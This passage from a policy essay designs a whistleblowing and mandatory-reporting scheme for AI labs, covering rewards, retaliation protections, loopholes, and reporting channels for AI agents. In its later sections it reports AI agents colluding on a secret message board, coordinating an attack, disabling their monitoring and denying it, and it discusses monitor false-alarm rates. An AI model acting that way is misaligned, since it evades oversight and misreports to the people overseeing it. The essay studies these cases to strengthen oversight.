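| A $25,000 reward with a 50% chance of acceptance | $12,500 |
| A $100,000 reward with a 50% chance of acceptance | $50,000 |
| A $50,000 fine for silence with a 10% chance of discovery | $5,000 |
| Cutting the chance of retaliation from 10% to 2% | $160,000 |
| Putting 80% of his shares beyond the employer's reach | $160,000 |
| Both protections together | $192,000 |

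A reward alone would have to be $420,000 to offset the whole cost. A fine alone would have to be $2.1 million, and the threat of a fine that large would make staff report everything. Both protections together reduce the cost to $18,000. The scheme's $25,000 reward and fine together offset $17,500 of that, so he would report if a clear conscience were worth more than $500 to him. Without the protections, it would have to be worth more than $192,500.

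For two years, the lab would therefore need the panel's consent to cancel a reporter's shares. During the first year, it would also need consent to dismiss or demote the reporter or cut their pay. The panel would also check for quieter forms of retaliation. OpenAI already does this 30 to 45 days after closing a case, according to AIWI. A second check should follow the next round of bonuses and promotions, when a resentful manager has the best opportunity to retaliate. The estimate that these rules would cut the risk from 10% to 2% is a guess.

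The engineer with the router faces almost no risk of retaliation. If she values two hours of writing at $500, a 50% chance of even the smallest first-report reward is worth at least that much. Modest payments mainly compensate people for the effort of writing up a finding. They are worth making because findings like hers might otherwise go unreported, but a lab shouldn't expect $25,000 to persuade an employee who fears retaliation to report.

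### People whose job is to find dangers

At $25,000 per serious finding, a professional tester who made ten a year would earn $250,000 on top of a salary. That would be expensive and would encourage testers to choose whichever tests paid best. But if testers received no rewards, one could quietly pass a finding to a friend in another department, who would collect the full $25,000 and share it.

The scheme would pay testers a fifth of the normal reward for findings within their written test plan, close to a typical German inventor's share factor. A serious finding would then earn $5,000 instead of $25,000, and ten would earn $50,000. A finding outside the plan would earn the full amount, since nobody had assigned the tester to look there. A tester could still gain by tipping off a friend, who would report the finding and split the $25,000 evenly. Logs of who first opened a transcript would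 make this risky, but they wouldn't record a tip given in person.

Testers would get the same protection and deadlines as everyone else. These probably matter more to them than the money, because they regularly report unwelcome results to the managers their careers depend on.

### A manager who renames the problem

Companies have often escaped reporting rules by arguing about definitions. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers told American regulators that certain faults were not safety defects, and one later recalled cars for the same faults. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting rules, so companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

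OpenAI drew a similar distinction in 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, it handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident but regarded the later wiki incident as something closer to a research finding. The distinction may have been sincere, since only the break-in had security consequences for another company, but it affected how quickly outsiders heard about the problem. The EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

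The scheme's list describes what the model did, which would leave a manager less to argue about. A model that switches off its monitoring meets the definition whether the lab calls the event an incident, a bug or an interesting result. The reporter would also write directly to the findings officer, so a manager couldn't reduce the transcripts to "occasional errors in tool use". If someone told a manager in conversation, the manager would also have a duty to report, which would make it harder to keep the matter off the record.

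The exemption for behaviour that a test plan predicted is the most likely loophole, because a manager might claim afterwards that an alarming session was part of a test. A plan would therefore count only if it named the behaviour and was written and dated before the session.

The panel would also reread a random sample of rejected reports. If the officer rejected 500 reports in a quarter, ten of them wrongly, a sample of 50 would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten. Over four such quarters, the chance would rise to nearly 99%.

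### Staff who stop looking

If staff must report what they know, knowing less can be safer for them. A team could run fewer tests, keep logs for a shorter time or stop writing things down. Wei and Heim cite evidence that companies facing lawsuits sometimes keep fewer records on purpose.

Rewards give people a reason to look for problems, but launch bonuses may give them a stronger reason not to. Suppose five people could run one more day of tests, with a 2% chance of a serious finding. Each would expect to gain $100 from a shared $25,000 reward. If the finding delayed the launch and cost each of them a $20,000 bonus, each would expect to lose $400. The scheme would therefore require the lab to pay launch bonuses on the original date whenever an accepted finding caused the delay.

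The scheme would also set a minimum amount of testing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs publish certain benchmark scores after every major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Safety tests could follow the same calendar. Staff would have to report any skipped or shortened test, the only reportable item that is not itself a dangerous finding. Labs would also have to keep complete logs for two years. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), an industry coalition of more than 120 organisations is developing a similar framework for security incidents involving AI agents, which would require members to disclose some incidents and keep detailed records of them.

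These rules would catch a team that stopped testing, but not one that tested without much curiosity. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Hiding a known danger requires everyone who has seen it to stay quiet, but if nobody looked for the danger, nobody has anything to report.

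Outside testers are a better remedy for that. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. The panel could commission a few such exercises a year and compare the testers' findings with what staff had reported.

### When an AI agent sees it first

A duty on staff applies only once a person has seen something. In the logging case, the lab might use another AI model to read the 400 transcripts. If that model summarised three sessions as tool crashes, the researcher would see nothing odd and have nothing to report.

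Neither a reward nor a fine can make staff report something they have not seen. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 OpenAI's models began to collude on cybersecurity tests through a secret message board, and that staff did not notice for weeks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents later used a similar board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face over several days.

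*Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a post about METR's investigation, quotes one of the agents, which concluded that another agent was acting maliciously and decided not to take part. If that agent had been able to alert a findings officer and trained to do so, somebody might have stopped the attack earlier.

*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes giving AI agents this kind of channel. It argues that staff will lose detailed knowledge of a lab's work as AI takes over more of the research, while agents will read the code, messages and logs that contain the evidence. In one example from its draft instructions on when to report, an agent notices that someone has changed a safety test to skip three cases. The agent should first check the records, and it should not report if they show that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones.

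The essay is mostly about human misconduct. It argues that reporting is unnecessary when a misaligned AI is at fault, because people can inspect and correct the AI directly, though this could change if AI systems learn to resist correction. But people can correct a model only after they notice that something is wrong, and at OpenAI noticing took weeks.

Agents would have an easier task reporting dangerous findings than the one the essay describes. The essay suggests that agents investigating a person may need private workspaces and reasoning hidden from that person, and acknowledges that these could help a misaligned model scheme. Most dangerous findings have no human culprit, so an agent could openly tell both its user and the findings officer. The policy would therefore let agents report model behavior and changes to safety tests, but not accuse people.

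This would also suit labs that worry about models informing on their users. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which the essay quotes, describes whistleblowing by the model as unintended. The company recommends against giving the model powerful tools in settings where it might find evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing.

Other reporting channels for agents are already appearing. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposed letting agents report incidents involving other agents, and two hotlines for this purpose opened in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Some agents write to strangers, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, who described two emails he received from them as "vaguely coherent" in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. An internal channel would at least keep details of a dangerous capability from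 reaching strangers.

AI agents have no shares or careers to lose, so the fear of retaliation that silences staff may not affect them the same way. Their reports can still be wrong or dishonest. OpenAI's agent denied weakening the monitoring, which is a reason not to rely on what a model, or a closely related model, reports about its behavior.

False alarms are the larger practical problem. Suppose a lab runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A monitoring model flags eight of the ten, along with 0.5% of the harmless sessions. The findings officer would receive 508 reports a day, and only 1.6% would be real. If a second model then passed on 90% of the real reports and 2% of the false ones, about 17 a day would remain, few enough for a person to read, and roughly seven of them would be real. The calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, which is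 doubtful if the same company trained both.

Slavkovik and colleagues include a similar check in their design, which protects an agent's disclosure only if the agent had privileged access to the information, alleges real wrongdoing, uses an authorised channel and isn't contradicted by reliable records. Reports normally go to the company's compliance department first, but urgent ones can go directly to an independent auditor or a regulator.

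Under the scheme, an agent's report would start the lab's ten-day deadline even if nobody read it, so the lab couldn't argue that it hadn't discovered what its systems had recorded. A lab might respond by making its monitors less sensitive, so the panel would test them with planted examples.

The rewards also need a rule for problems found with AI agents. An employee who only forwarded a monitor's alert would get nothing, while someone who designed a new search that found a previously unknown problem would get the full reward. Without this rule, the fastest way to earn money would be to have hundreds of agents look for reportable transcripts.

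### What employers would object to

The levy and a six-person findings team, at $400,000 a person, would together cost a lab about $4.4 million a year, less than 1% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53. Filing reports would take little time. If 1,000 employees each wrote two reports a year and spent three hours on each, that would take 6,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs. Reproducing findings and delaying launches would cost much more. No design can avoid these costs if sound findings are to change anything, so the employers' complaint about slower research is partly right.

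Overlapping rules could add needless work. Wei and Heim report that 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, and some are duplicates. A lab should be able to send the same report to the findings officer, California and the EU.

Leaks are a more serious concern because a good report may contain instructions for an attack. The full report would stay on the lab's secure system, where panel members would read it. According to METR, two of its employees and a contractor worked inside OpenAI this way for a total of six days. The panel would keep only a digital fingerprint of each report, a short code calculated from the file. If the lab later altered the report, the code would no longer match. The regulator would receive the dangerous details only if it needed them to make a decision.

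Company lawyers would worry about legal discovery, in which someone suing the lab can demand its internal documents. A report warning of a danger six months before an accident could cost the company a lot in a lawsuit. Staff may also worry about courts obtaining their reports. In a survey of American health workers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

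The scheme would keep reports out of civil lawsuits but leave the underlying logs available. A lab that missed the deadline for replying to a report would lose that report's protection, which would give its lawyers a reason to want reports answered. Victims would still lose some evidence of what the lab knew. Manufacturers have used secret settlements and court orders to hide dangerous products, so a legislature might reasonably decide that victims would lose too much.

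### How the duty could turn against staff

Advocates for whistleblowers have the strongest objection, which is that an employer could use the duty to punish the people it was meant to help. If a researcher watched an odd behaviour for six weeks before he was confident enough to report it, his employer could dismiss him for missing the two-day deadline. If he told a regulator first, the company could accuse him of bypassing the findings officer. Colleagues who had seen the same transcripts and said nothing would be safer, because nobody would know they had noticed the behaviour.

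Four rules would reduce this danger:

- Only the regulator could punish someone for silence, and an employer could not cite the duty as grounds for dismissal or a smaller bonus.
- A late report would still satisfy the duty if it arrived before anyone else had revealed the problem. Lateness could reduce the reward but could not lead to a fine.
- A report to the regulator would count as a report to the findings officer.
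- The deadline would start when the person understood what they had seen, and the regulator would have to prove when that was.

The law would also have to protect these reporters explicitly instead of relying on the usual idea of a whistleblower. Slavkovik and colleagues quote a definition of whistleblowing as "a deliberate non-obligatory act of disclosure" to someone outside the organisation. A person who obeyed a duty to report internally would not meet that definition, because the report would be obligatory and made to someone inside the organisation.

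An employer could still find another pretext, such as a breach of confidentiality rules, which OpenAI alleged against the three researchers it dismissed. The panel's power to block a dismissal would help, but only if the employee could argue the case well. American aviation runs some of its reporting programmes with unions, but Wei and Heim note that unions hardly exist in the AI industry. The levy should therefore also pay for independent lawyers to advise staff before and after they report.

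If these safeguards proved too weak, a legislature could keep the duty and drop the fine. The fine offsets only $5,000 of the researcher's $210,000 cost, and a modest reward is enough for the engineer with the router. In Schmolke and Utikal's experiment, an instruction to report had an effect even without a penalty. Without the fine, some people who care little about either the danger or the money would no longer report, but dropping it would also remove the threat most easily used against staff who speak up.
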